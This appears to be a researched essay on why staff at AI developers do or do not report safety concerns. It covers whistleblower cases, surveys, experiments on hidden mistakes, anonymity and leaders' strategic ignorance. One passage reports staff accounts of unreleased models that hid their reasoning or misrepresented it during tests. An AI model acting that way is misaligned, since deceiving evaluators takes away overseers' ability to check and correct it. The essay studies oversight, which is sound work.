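OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a long podcast interview. He says he wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with members of the board after a serious security incident, and that management reprimanded him for it. He says OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent the memo. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he describes the leak as a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers.

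OpenAI later told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. Mowshowitz warns that parts of Aschenbrenner's story may be missing or inaccurate. If the story is accurate, going to the board was the riskiest thing Aschenbrenner did, although directors are the people best placed to act when managers don't.

OpenAI twice gave mishandled information as its reason for dismissing people who had raised safety concerns. The company may be using its confidentiality rules to punish critics, but researchers who worry about safety also have more reason to talk to outside experts, and so more chances to break those rules or to come under suspicion when something leaks. Four dismissals are too few to show which explanation is right. The difference may not matter much to staff who are deciding whether to speak, because in both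 cases the people who work hardest on safety with outsiders run the greatest risk.

Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. He accused OpenAI of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products". Soon after he left, OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards within 90 days. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Leike had direct access to the company's leaders but presumably could not persuade them.

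Timnit Gebru's manager at Google had approved her research paper on the risks of AI before executives blocked its publication, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases. She left in December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her. About 7,000 people signed an open letter in protest, members of Congress made inquiries, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. Research is an easily overlooked way to raise a concern. A paper lets everyone check the evidence, but a company that controls publication can block it for reasons that look like ordinary quality control.

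In all these cases, someone senior at the company knew of the employee's concern before the employee left. The cases therefore offer little evidence about executives who never hear of a problem, and more about what happens when leaders hear of one and disagree, or think the employee has gone about it the wrong way.

### Who appears in the case collections

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named insiders, including Gebru, and in the other 16 staff spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named insiders tried internal channels before going outside. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google for answers about a censored search engine it was building for China, then resigned. The share who started internally is higher than in Beri and Baker's cases, but with only six people the difference could easily be due to chance.

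AIWI also found that every named case led to some change at the company. This is weak evidence of an employee's chances of success, because a collection meant to document what whistleblowers have achieved will mostly include people who achieved something. Some of the changes were also modest. After Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, the company updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. The consequences for the whistleblowers varied widely. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, faced surveillance and sanctions, and won two legal cases. He received about £10,000 and is still out of work. Another of the six remains at the company where they raised their concerns.

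One of the anonymous cases closely resembles the engineer's. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions of the models rather than the ones it released. The insiders described a practice, whereas the engineer found a single mismatch by accident, but both problems would have misled readers of the published results in the same way. The collection doesn't record whether any of the insiders had raised the problem internally first.

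At xAI, by contrast, AIWI reports that the safety team raised concerns internally about staff's exposure to child sexual abuse material, and that nobody acted on them. Another case from the collection, from February 2026, may make insiders more hesitant to talk to reporters. OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to identify employees with access to information that appeared in news articles.

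AIWI concludes that in each of the 16 cases internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because AIWI worked from public sources, which seldom record informal conversations, and didn't ask the companies to corroborate those sources.

Selection is the greater difficulty, as it was with Beri and Baker's cases. Suppose staff at one company raise 100 safety concerns in a year, and their managers settle 95 of them in conversation. A collection like AIWI's could contain at most the other five, and the company would look as if it never listened. At another company, 100 people might notice problems and say nothing, and the collection would contain no cases at all. The missing cases include both the best and the worst outcomes, and nobody knows which are more common. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*,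 which covered the departures of 2024, observed that most employees seemed content and that people still competed for jobs at OpenAI. Those employees may have had no concerns, or had concerns and kept them to themselves.

### What staff say about formal channels

Surveys could reach some of these missing people, but the evidence so far is thin. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report that described significant safety worries among staff at leading AI companies. A co-author of the report told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". This is evidence that staff were worried at the time, but not that they reported their concerns or that anyone ignored them.

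AIWI has asked more directly about reporting. In interviews it described in 2025, current and former staff of leading AI companies said that many employees don't know about, understand or trust their employer's internal system. One said they weren't well informed about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Asking how to report a colleague already reveals that an employee may have something to report. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, and that kind of retaliation is the hardest to prove.

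The interviews took place before SB 53 required companies to notify staff of their rights, so awareness may have improved since. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence that these fears exist, but not of how common they are.

AIWI has developed a larger survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels they use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI includes questions on industry details to identify respondents who don't work at these companies. It has promised a report but won't compare companies. Staff choose whether to take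 part, so the answers won't give a reliable percentage for the whole workforce, but they could still be useful. For instance, if most respondents who had seen a problem didn't know where to report it, telling staff more clearly where to go would be an obvious and inexpensive thing to try.

In a separate survey, junior researchers at AI safety organisations such as METR and Redwood are asked whether seniority makes people there hold back. These organisations are not developers, so the answers may not apply to a company with a product to release.

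### Open letters, group chats and resignations

AI staff have raised many of their public concerns about safety jointly. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support a culture of open criticism, and set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

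Seven of the signatories gave their names, but AIWI's list shows that only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for one of the companies. Of the six who stayed anonymous, four were then employed at OpenAI. Signing by name was safer for those who had left, and most current employees withheld their names. California has since required large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, though AIWI accepts that nobody can trace how much the campaign contributed to that.

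The 2024 signatories wanted better ways to raise concerns. In the summer of 2026, Wang and others at several major developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

The Hugging Face hack made such views more common, or at least easier to express. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Irish Times, described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google talking in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners about how to organise. Its evidence for this came from a dozen employees across the companies, most of them unnamed. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A colleague wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had said what everyone there had already been saying. Six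 of the dozen employees told the paper that some staff were now urging top executives to pause development.

Others then spoke under their own names while keeping their jobs, including Julie Steele at OpenAI, Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged staff who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Later that month David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

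These people ran less risk of standing alone than the signatories of 2024. Executives were making similar statements within days, so an employee who called for a slowdown soon held the same public position as company leaders. That does not mean someone with an unwelcome finding about a particular model was equally safe, and the dismissals at OpenAI three weeks later suggest caution.

In November, Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it during tests. Staff were arguing over whether to keep new models inside the companies and whether to train more at all. Several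 employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that leaders would choose profits over safety.

The sources were all anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. Two dozen people are also a small share of the companies' thousands of employees, so "many" is hard to assess. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which supports part of the employees' concerns. Neither company confirmed that its staff had lost confidence in the models. Casar called for the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

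### Why so much of this happened outside formal channels

The best-known staff concerns of 2026 spread through Slack, Signal, open letters and newspapers. Staff may also have used the companies' formal channels heavily that year, but the companies don't publish figures on those channels.

The subject of the concerns partly explains this. A formal channel suits an employee who knows something that management doesn't. Most of the staff who spoke in September thought that their companies were moving too fast. Executives had already heard this, and some had said it themselves. These employees disagreed with management, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's published channel gives staff a way to win such a disagreement.

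Acting together gives staff some bargaining power. Wiblin argues that pressure from staff works partly because companies fear losing people they need, and partly because many people inside want to do the right thing. His argument is plausible for researchers whom every competitor would like to hire, but weaker for contractors and junior staff, who are easier to replace and may see just as many problems. Large numbers also give some protection, because dismissing several hundred signatories, unlike dismissing three, would cripple a research department.

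An open letter is of little use for a problem like the engineer's. Hundreds of people can sign a statement that development is too fast, but only one person may know about a mismatched version number, and she can't describe it publicly without revealing confidential details of a test. Even with colleagues who all agree that the company is careless, she might not mention the log because it seems trivial compared with the fate of humanity. Executives who receive a general appeal to slow down also don't learn which of next week's releases to stop.

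Open discussion might make the engineer more willing to report by showing her that colleagues share her worries. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme, and that this was now changing. Many researchers are warning of catastrophe in September 2026, but the engineer may have a different fear, that she will hold up a launch over a version number and turn out to be wrong.

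## Why employees stay silent, and what anonymity changes

The fear of holding up a launch for nothing is one of several costs that an engineer might weigh against the good a report could do. A simple rule helps to separate them. She reports her concern if

pB + m + rS > qC + e

On the left, p is the chance that the report changes something, B is how much she values that change, and m is the moral satisfaction of having spoken up. Also on the left, r is the chance that colleagues see her speak up, and S is their approval, which is negative if they disapprove. On the right, q is the chance of retaliation, C is the harm it would do her, and e is the effort of reporting.

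The rule is an original illustration, not a research finding, and the numbers are arbitrary. Let B = 100, m = 5, S = −10, C = 100 and e = 5.

| Situation | p | r | q | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, little hope of change | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 25 | Silence |
| Named report, more hope of change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | Report |
| Anonymous report | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 15 | 10 | Report |
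| Anonymous report that nobody can follow up | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Tie |

In the first row, the left side is 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 and the right side is 20 + 5 = 25, so she stays silent. Raising p to 0.3 is enough to make her report, even though retaliation is as likely as before. A leader who reduced only the chance of retaliation would have to cut it from 0.2 to below 0.05 to get the same result. Anonymity cuts q to 0.05 and also protects her from colleagues' disapproval, so she reports even though change is unlikely. But if p halves because nobody can ask her a follow-up question, the two sides are equal.

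B includes only the change's benefit to the employee herself. A dangerous release might do the public enormous harm, but she would bear a small part of that harm and all of the retaliation. It can therefore be sensible for her to stay silent even when her silence is terrible for everybody else.

Hardly any employees actually do this calculation, but the rule helps identify which terms matter most in practice and whether a proposed remedy changes any of them.

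### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising, recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them could recall an important matter that they had not felt able to bring up, and just over half described themselves as usually at ease when voicing concerns. The subject they most often kept to themselves was a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance (37.5%). The engineer's discovery partly belongs in this category, because if she reports the version number, the evaluations team may think she is calling them careless.

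Employees most often told Milliken and colleagues that they stayed silent because they feared a negative label that would damage valued relationships. C can therefore be large even if nobody loses a job. The third most common reason was futility, the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to a Harvard Business Review passage in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

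The ranking doesn't show that fear has the larger effect. Someone who thinks a report is pointless may never worry about the consequences, and someone with both reasons may mention only one. The interviewees were also studying for a management degree while working, so they may have cared more than most people about how they looked to their superiors.

Later work supports a role for futility. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. But powerlessness could affect either side of the rule, because a powerless employee expects both that nobody will listen to her and that she will be unable to defend herself.

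Fear discourages reporting in physically dangerous work too. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) cites research in which more than a quarter of US construction workers said they had failed to report an injury, and fear of the consequences was a primary reason. It also quotes the panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City. Many workers told the panel that some incidents and near misses went unreported, partly because people feared blame or retaliation.

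Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers are a useful comparison because they spoke up despite such worries. Fear of retaliation weighed on 13 of them and not on five. The evidence for the other 12 was unclear, so the true share is between 43% and 83%. Fear of social harm, such as losing status among colleagues, weighed on between 47% and 77%. These fears were reasonable, since between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation and about half suffered career damage.

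At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, but this doesn't show that moral motives determine who speaks up, because the sample includes only people who did. Colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet may have felt just as strongly that it was wrong. Beri and Baker gathered what they could about such colleagues, but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish.

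The sample also contains only successful, well-known cases, and those involving retaliation may be overrepresented because they make better news stories. The engineer has no reason to expect a 60% chance of retaliation for filing a ticket about a version number.

### Unspoken rules and psychological safety

Staff may also stay silent without weighing the risks and benefits. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. The first of their four studies used interviews at a large corporation, where such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company.

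A short blog summary of their work, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five beliefs that significantly helped explain why employees stay silent. Employees believed that the boss identifies with whatever they criticise, and so will take the criticism personally. They thought they shouldn't bypass or embarrass the boss, or speak up without solid data or a solution. They also expected speaking up to have bad consequences for them.

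The belief that she needs solid data before speaking up would cause the engineer particular trouble, because she has only a mismatched number and no proof that the newer model is more dangerous. To get proof, she would need the evaluations team to rerun the test, and if she waits for it, the model may be released first. The belief that she shouldn't bypass her boss would lead her to the manager responsible for the release date, even at a company like OpenAI, whose policy lets her go to Compliance at any time.

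Detert and Edmondson trace beliefs about the risks of speaking up to early socialisation and argue that people apply them without conscious thought. If so, employees bring these beliefs into a new job. A company could almost eliminate the risk of retaliation and still receive very few reports, because its staff are relying on their experience with a teacher or an earlier boss.

Edmondson's 1999 paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes psychological safety as a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a person for speaking up. In the rule, psychological safety lowers the q and C that people expect, but it does not by itself raise p. A team can be kind to everyone who raises a concern and still release the model. After this has happened a few times, an engineer may stop raising concerns.

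The belief is also specific to a team. The engineer may feel safe with her own colleagues and much less safe telling the evaluations team, whom she barely knows, that they tested the wrong model.

The effect of a safe atmosphere on reporting is hard to measure, because a team that reports twice as many mistakes as another may be twice as open or may make twice as many mistakes. Sloof and colleagues note that earlier research on how workplaces handle errors, including some of Edmondson's, relied on observation, field experiments or invented scenarios, and that real mistakes often go undetected for some time. They avoided this problem by studying mistakes people made in a laboratory, where they knew about every one.

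### Hidden mistakes in the laboratory

In the first experiment by Sloof and colleagues, 264 participants formed teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did simple sums and a task in which they had to name the colour a word was written in, such as blue for the word "gray". Workers made mistakes in about half of the rounds. Each worker learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and could tell the team or keep quiet.

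The manager then chose between two projects. The ambitious one paid each team member €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, while the backup always paid €4. Any mistake by a worker made the ambitious project fail. It also failed a fifth of the time through bad luck, so a worker who had hidden a mistake could blame the failure on that. Finally, the manager could fine the workers up to €2 in total.

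Workers hid 34% of their mistakes. The futility of disclosure can't explain this, because managers chose the backup about 95% of the time when someone disclosed a mistake. Team members also earned less when a mistake went undisclosed, averaging €2.17 before fines, compared with €3.88 when somebody disclosed it.

Fear of being fined explains only part of the workers' silence. Managers fined the team less in total when someone had disclosed a mistake than when nobody had and the ambitious project failed, but most of the fine fell on the person who disclosed. A worker who had made a mistake lost €0.54 on average if they alone disclosed, and €0.09 if only their teammate did. On average, disclosing a mistake cost a worker €0.18 more in fines than hiding it, which Sloof and colleagues call the honesty penalty. But disclosing could also gain the worker €2 by changing the manager's choice of project.

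Workers may have stayed silent in the hope that a teammate would own up and take the fine. This would have made financial sense only if they thought the teammate was at least 93% likely to have made a mistake and disclosed it. Their average estimates imply a chance closer to 37%. Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers also wanted to look capable, even in front of strangers who didn't know their names.

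A second experiment, with 144 new participants, raised the maximum fine to €12 and the largest prize to €40. Workers hid 43% of their mistakes, though the increase from 34% could be due to chance. The honesty penalty was €0.17, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In a laboratory experiment with real workers and real money, Sloof and colleagues found that higher stakes changed neither the fines nor how much workers hid. They had expected workers to hide more when more money was at stake, because managers would be angrier. A vignette study with 243 people misleadingly made this look plausible. Participants imagined managing a factory and gave a mechanic who had admitted a mistake an average bonus of $874 when the factory could have made $600 that day, but $674 when it could have made $10,000.

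Keeping teams together for ten rounds made no detectable difference either, although it gave managers a chance to become known for leniency. Hiding became more common with experience, rising from roughly 30% in the first rounds to 45% by the last. Managers also differed, so an employee with a new manager doesn't know how that manager will respond to a disclosed mistake. About half punished workers more for disclosing a mistake than for an unexplained failure, 35% did the opposite, and 16% never punished anyone.

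These experiments are closest to the case of the evaluator who ran the wrong test, since he has his own mistake to admit and perhaps a teammate who could admit it first, while the engineer would be reporting someone else's mistake. Participants were about 20 years old on average, were paid small sums and had no job to lose, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often AI staff hide mistakes. But the experiments do show that people may stay silent even when a report would almost certainly work and the punishment is small. An AI developer that promises not to punish honest mistakes should not assume it will hear about all of them.

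### How a hierarchy filters reports

The chance that a report changes something also depends on the people who pass it from the engineer to the executive. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) summarises Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men", which explains why these people may alter what they pass on. The theory applies where a boss judges an employee's work by personal opinion instead of a measurable result. If the employee's finding contradicts what the boss already believes, the boss may doubt the employee's competence. Checking the finding would settle the matter but takes time, so the boss often relies on the original belief. An employee who foresees this moves the report closer to what the boss expects. The boss then hears agreement from everyone, including employees who are not inclined to flatter.

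The engineer is unlikely to misreport a version number, because anyone can check it in a minute. But whether three weeks of extra training made the model more dangerous is a matter of judgement, and if her boss is confident about the release, she has a reason to sound less worried than she is.

McEntire's analysis suggests separating the person who receives the information from the person who evaluates the employee, which is an argument for letting the engineer report to someone other than her own manager. McEntire goes further and calls organisational dysfunction a "physics problem", which is too strong. Prendergast's theory describes what employees would do under certain incentives. McEntire's three case studies, of Nokia, the Challenger disaster and Wells Fargo, are all famous failures, so they can't show how often bad news gets through.

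Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested whether hierarchy changes how much information middle managers pass on. Economists had predicted that managers with more superiors would pass on more, because somebody above them could catch a bad idea. Organisational psychologists expected the opposite. Morrison and Milliken (2000) had suggested that centralised decision-making makes employees feel they lack control, which leads them to keep quiet.

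Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas from staff at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether superiors should assess it for use across the business. Managers in more hierarchical divisions sent fewer ideas up, even after the researchers controlled for division size and differences between ideas and managers. Hierarchy had no visible effect on how many ideas managers kept for local use, which they and their peers decided on themselves. That suggests the managers were not simply less interested in new ideas. But the company had only three main product divisions, so something else peculiar to one of them could have produced the result.

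In a laboratory experiment, 60 students each played an employee with one or two simulated superiors and chose which of ten ideas to send upward. They sent far fewer when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of negative feedback seemed to matter much less.

This doesn't clearly show that futility matters more than fear, because the model behind the experiment represents lack of control as an administrative cost for every idea passed up the hierarchy. In the decision rule, such a cost belongs to e at least as much as to p. The ideas were also suggestions for improvement, and someone who suggests a bad idea for a shampoo isn't accusing anyone, whereas a safety report often implies that someone senior approved something they shouldn't have. Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite studies from the 1970s suggesting that people were particularly reluctant to give their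 superiors negative information.

Managers who withhold only some reports can still deter employees from making them. Suppose an executive would act on 30% of reports like the engineer's, which is enough for her to speak up in the example. If her manager passes on only half of them, p falls to 0.15 and the left side of the rule falls to 15, below the 25 on the right. She then stays silent, and the executive who might have acted on her report may conclude that there are no problems.

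### What anonymity can and cannot hide

Anonymity should lower the risk of retaliation, because an employer can't easily retaliate against someone it can't identify. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those four later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mostly because they chose famous cases and because the stress of whistleblowing may have led people to make worse decisions. The low number is therefore poor evidence that few employees want an anonymous channel.

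Anonymity makes follow-up harder. Whoever investigates the mismatch will want to know which log the engineer read and whether she saw the same problem elsewhere. A channel that lets investigators send questions to an anonymous reporter avoids much of this difficulty. In the example, such a channel could keep p at 0.1 and prevent the tie.

The company's response can also give the reporter away. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem using game theory. Applied to a company, its model has leaders who want to stop a manager from misbehaving and an employee who knows what the manager has done. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate if the leaders intervene. If they intervene only after a report, every intervention reveals that the employee has talked, so the manager knows when to retaliate. Leaders who act on every report can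 therefore make reporting more dangerous.

The remedy is reporter deniability, which means that someone who reports a problem can credibly deny having done so. Leaders can provide it by making interventions depend less on reports. Suppose that staff at an AI developer report problems with 5 of every 100 safety tests. The company rechecks those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which is 19 more. Only five of the 24 rechecks followed a report, so an evaluations team that blamed every recheck on a colleague's report would be wrong about four times in five. The company has to do 19 extra rechecks, though some of them may catch mistakes that nobody had noticed.

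Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, applied the same idea to a survey. They interviewed 2,245 workers by phone at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to hear more from employees. The questions covered threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by the worker's direct supervisor. For some randomly selected workers, the survey system recorded two answers in every ten as "yes" whatever the worker said, so anyone who saw a recorded "yes" could not tell whether the worker had complained.

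When interviewers asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. When the system added automatic "yes" answers and the researchers corrected for them, these rates were 45%, 290% and 271% higher. Each rate rose by between four and five percentage points, but the relative increases differ widely because the starting rates were so different.

Removing the names of the worker's team and supervisor from the record, which is closer to ordinary anonymity, did not significantly increase reporting. Having the interviewer chat for longer to build trust didn't either. Workers may not have felt very anonymous while talking to someone who had just phoned them.

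The method also gives workers less reason to stay silent. The system may record a worker's false "no" as a "yes", so denying what happened protects her less.

In an older technique, from 1965, respondents do the randomising themselves. A worker might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows one or two, and otherwise answer truthfully. But frightened people can say "no" whatever the die shows. As more of them do so, a larger share of the remaining "yes" answers comes from people with something to report, so a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Automatic recording avoids this, but workers have to trust that the system works as the company claims.

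### Recovering the true rate

Because the company knows how often the system adds a "yes", it can work out roughly how many people meant to give one. The formula is:

true share = (recorded share − automatic share) ÷ (1 − automatic share)

Suppose an AI developer asks 200 employees whether they have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year. The system changes a random 20% of answers to "yes", whatever the employee said, and the company records 52 "yes" answers, or 26%. The true share is (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.075, or 15 people. The other 185 said "no", and the system changed a fifth of their answers, or 37, to "yes", which brings the total to 52. If somebody leaks one employee's recorded "yes", there is a 71% chance (37 in 52) that the employee answered "no".

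If the system makes a separate random draw for each person, the estimate will typically be off by about seven people, which is a lot when the answer is 15. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by fixing the number of automatic answers in advance. With exactly 40 among the 200, the typical error falls to about two people. But they note that a fixed number gives workers less protection if the data leak. In a team of five with exactly one automatic "yes", two recorded yeses prove that at least one person complained.

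Their analysis assumes that nobody falsely claims to have been harassed. This is reasonable when complaints carry heavy stigma, but less so for a vague question about safety, because staff who want to slow a launch might report concerns they don't have.

Because the survey system generates some "yes" answers at random, the company can't fairly discipline a manager over one. It also can't fix a faulty test without knowing which one it is. The survey might show that about 15 people are keeping concerns to themselves, but the engineer would still have to tell someone about the log.

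### Why a small AI team can defeat anonymity

Ordinary anonymity hides a reporter among the other people who could have sent the same message, and in a small AI team there may be very few of them. Suppose a report is based on a test log that only six people have opened. Three of them ran the test and are unlikely to have reported themselves, and a fourth has been on leave all week. If one of the remaining two was asking about version numbers at lunch, colleagues could guess who sent the report.

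The more useful an employee's report is, the easier it is to trace. If she gives the file, the date and the version numbers, the compliance team can check the problem immediately, but only a few people could have written the message. If she writes only that some tests may be out of date, hundreds of people could have sent it, but nobody will know where to look. Companies can also examine their access records, as OpenAI reportedly did when looking for the sources of press stories.

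If her manager guesses correctly, she can end up worse off than if she had signed her name. The chances of disapproval and retaliation return to 0.5 and 0.2, while p remains at 0.05 because nobody could follow up on the report. The left side of the rule falls to 5, against 25 on the right. Leaving the company might not solve the problem either, because her next manager may already know the last one. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect this to worsen the social consequences of whistleblowing.

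In the clothing factories, victims of sexual harassment were often the only ones on their team. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that where at least one worker on a team had been sexually harassed, the chance of a second victim was only 8%. A company that waited for two complaints before investigating, so that no one had to complain alone, would miss most cases. The engineer may likewise be the only person who has noticed the mismatch.

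Random rechecks should work better in a small team, because they disguise the company's response to a report and don't require many possible reporters. If the developer compares version numbers in a random fifth of its test logs before every release, a recheck of the log the engineer reported doesn't necessarily mean that anyone complained. This protects her only if whoever receives her report keeps it from the evaluations team and the company was already doing random rechecks when she filed it.

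## When leaders can say they did not know

Random rechecks make it harder for an evaluations team to work out who complained, but they don't help if the executive would prefer that nobody complained to her at all. She may have no wish to release a dangerous model. But once she reads that the cybersecurity test used an old checkpoint, she has to delay the launch or explain later why she didn't. If she never reads it, she can truthfully say she didn't know. Avoiding information because it would oblige you to act or take away an excuse is called strategic ignorance.

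### What knowing costs a leader

Suppose that fixing a problem costs the executive F, mostly in delay. If she leaves it alone, it causes harm with probability h. People then blame her, which costs her K if she knew about the problem and U if she didn't. An executive who knows can choose the cheaper of two options: fix the problem for F, or leave it and expect blame of hK. An executive who doesn't know can't fix anything, so her expected cost is hU. Not knowing is cheaper for her when

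hU < min(F, hK)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

Like the reporter's rule, this is an original illustration with arbitrary numbers. Let F = 10, h = 0.05, K = 400 and U = 100. If she does not know about the problem, her expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If she knows, leaving it would bring an expected loss of 0.05 × 400 = 20, so she fixes it and loses 10. That is twice her expected loss from not knowing, so she would rather not know. If ignorance were no excuse, U would also be 400. Her expected loss from not knowing would then be 20, and she would want someone to tell her. Her preference switches at U = 200, so in this example she has a selfish reason to ask questions only if people blame an ignorant leader at least half as harshly as an informed one.

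Most executives presumably also care about the harm itself. Let D be the value the executive puts on avoiding it, whether or not anyone blames her. Her loss from not knowing is then h(U + D). If D = 100, this loss is 10, equal to the cost of the fix. If D is any higher, she would rather know, so a leader who cares enough about the harm needs no threat of blame to want to know about it.

A leader can also have deniability without being ignorant, as long as nobody can prove that she knew. Let d be the chance that proof emerges after the harm. Ignoring D again, a leader who knows and does nothing expects to pay

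h[dK + (1 − d)U]

If d is 0.25, this is 0.05 × (100 + 300 × 0.25) = 8.75, which is less than the 10 she would pay for the fix. An executive who heard about the old checkpoint over coffee might therefore leave it alone, but she would fix it if the same news came in a signed memo.

### People who choose not to look

Economists have studied strategic ignorance mainly with a version of the dictator game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006). *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes how it worked. The dictator chose between option A, which paid him $6, and option B, which paid him $5. In the simple version, the other person got $1 under A and $5 under B, so the dictator could get them an extra $4 by giving up $1. About 74% of dictators chose B.

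In the second version, the other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. The dictator could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Only 56% clicked. Of the 44% who didn't, 86% took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the other person, only 25% took it.

A dictator who cared only about how much each person received would always have clicked, because the information was free and he needed it to choose well. Many dictators seem to have been generous in the simple version because they had no excuse for being selfish.

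Spiekermann mentions a kinder explanation from his work with Weiss. Some people may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Similarly, an executive might sincerely believe that she has to deal with the safety problems people bring her but doesn't have to look for others. A company could change her behaviour simply by making it clear that asking about problems is part of her job.

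Later studies support the basic finding. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for alternative explanations. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, added up the results of 14 published studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, had stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, is a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

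The rate at which people avoided information ranged from 16% to 73% across Grossman and Hua's 14 studies, so circumstances matter a lot. People avoid information more often under time pressure, so executives may be harder to reach with safety concerns in the last week before a launch. They also avoid it more when it is expensive to obtain or when fairness costs them more. Defaults can have a large effect. In one of Grossman's earlier experiments, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell again when the information appeared unless they declined it. But other researchers have found high levels of ignorance even when people had to choose it actively.

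An executive at an AI developer usually learns of a problem only if someone tells her or she asks. If the launch page showed the model version the company tested beside the version it is about to release, she would have to make an effort not to notice a mismatch.

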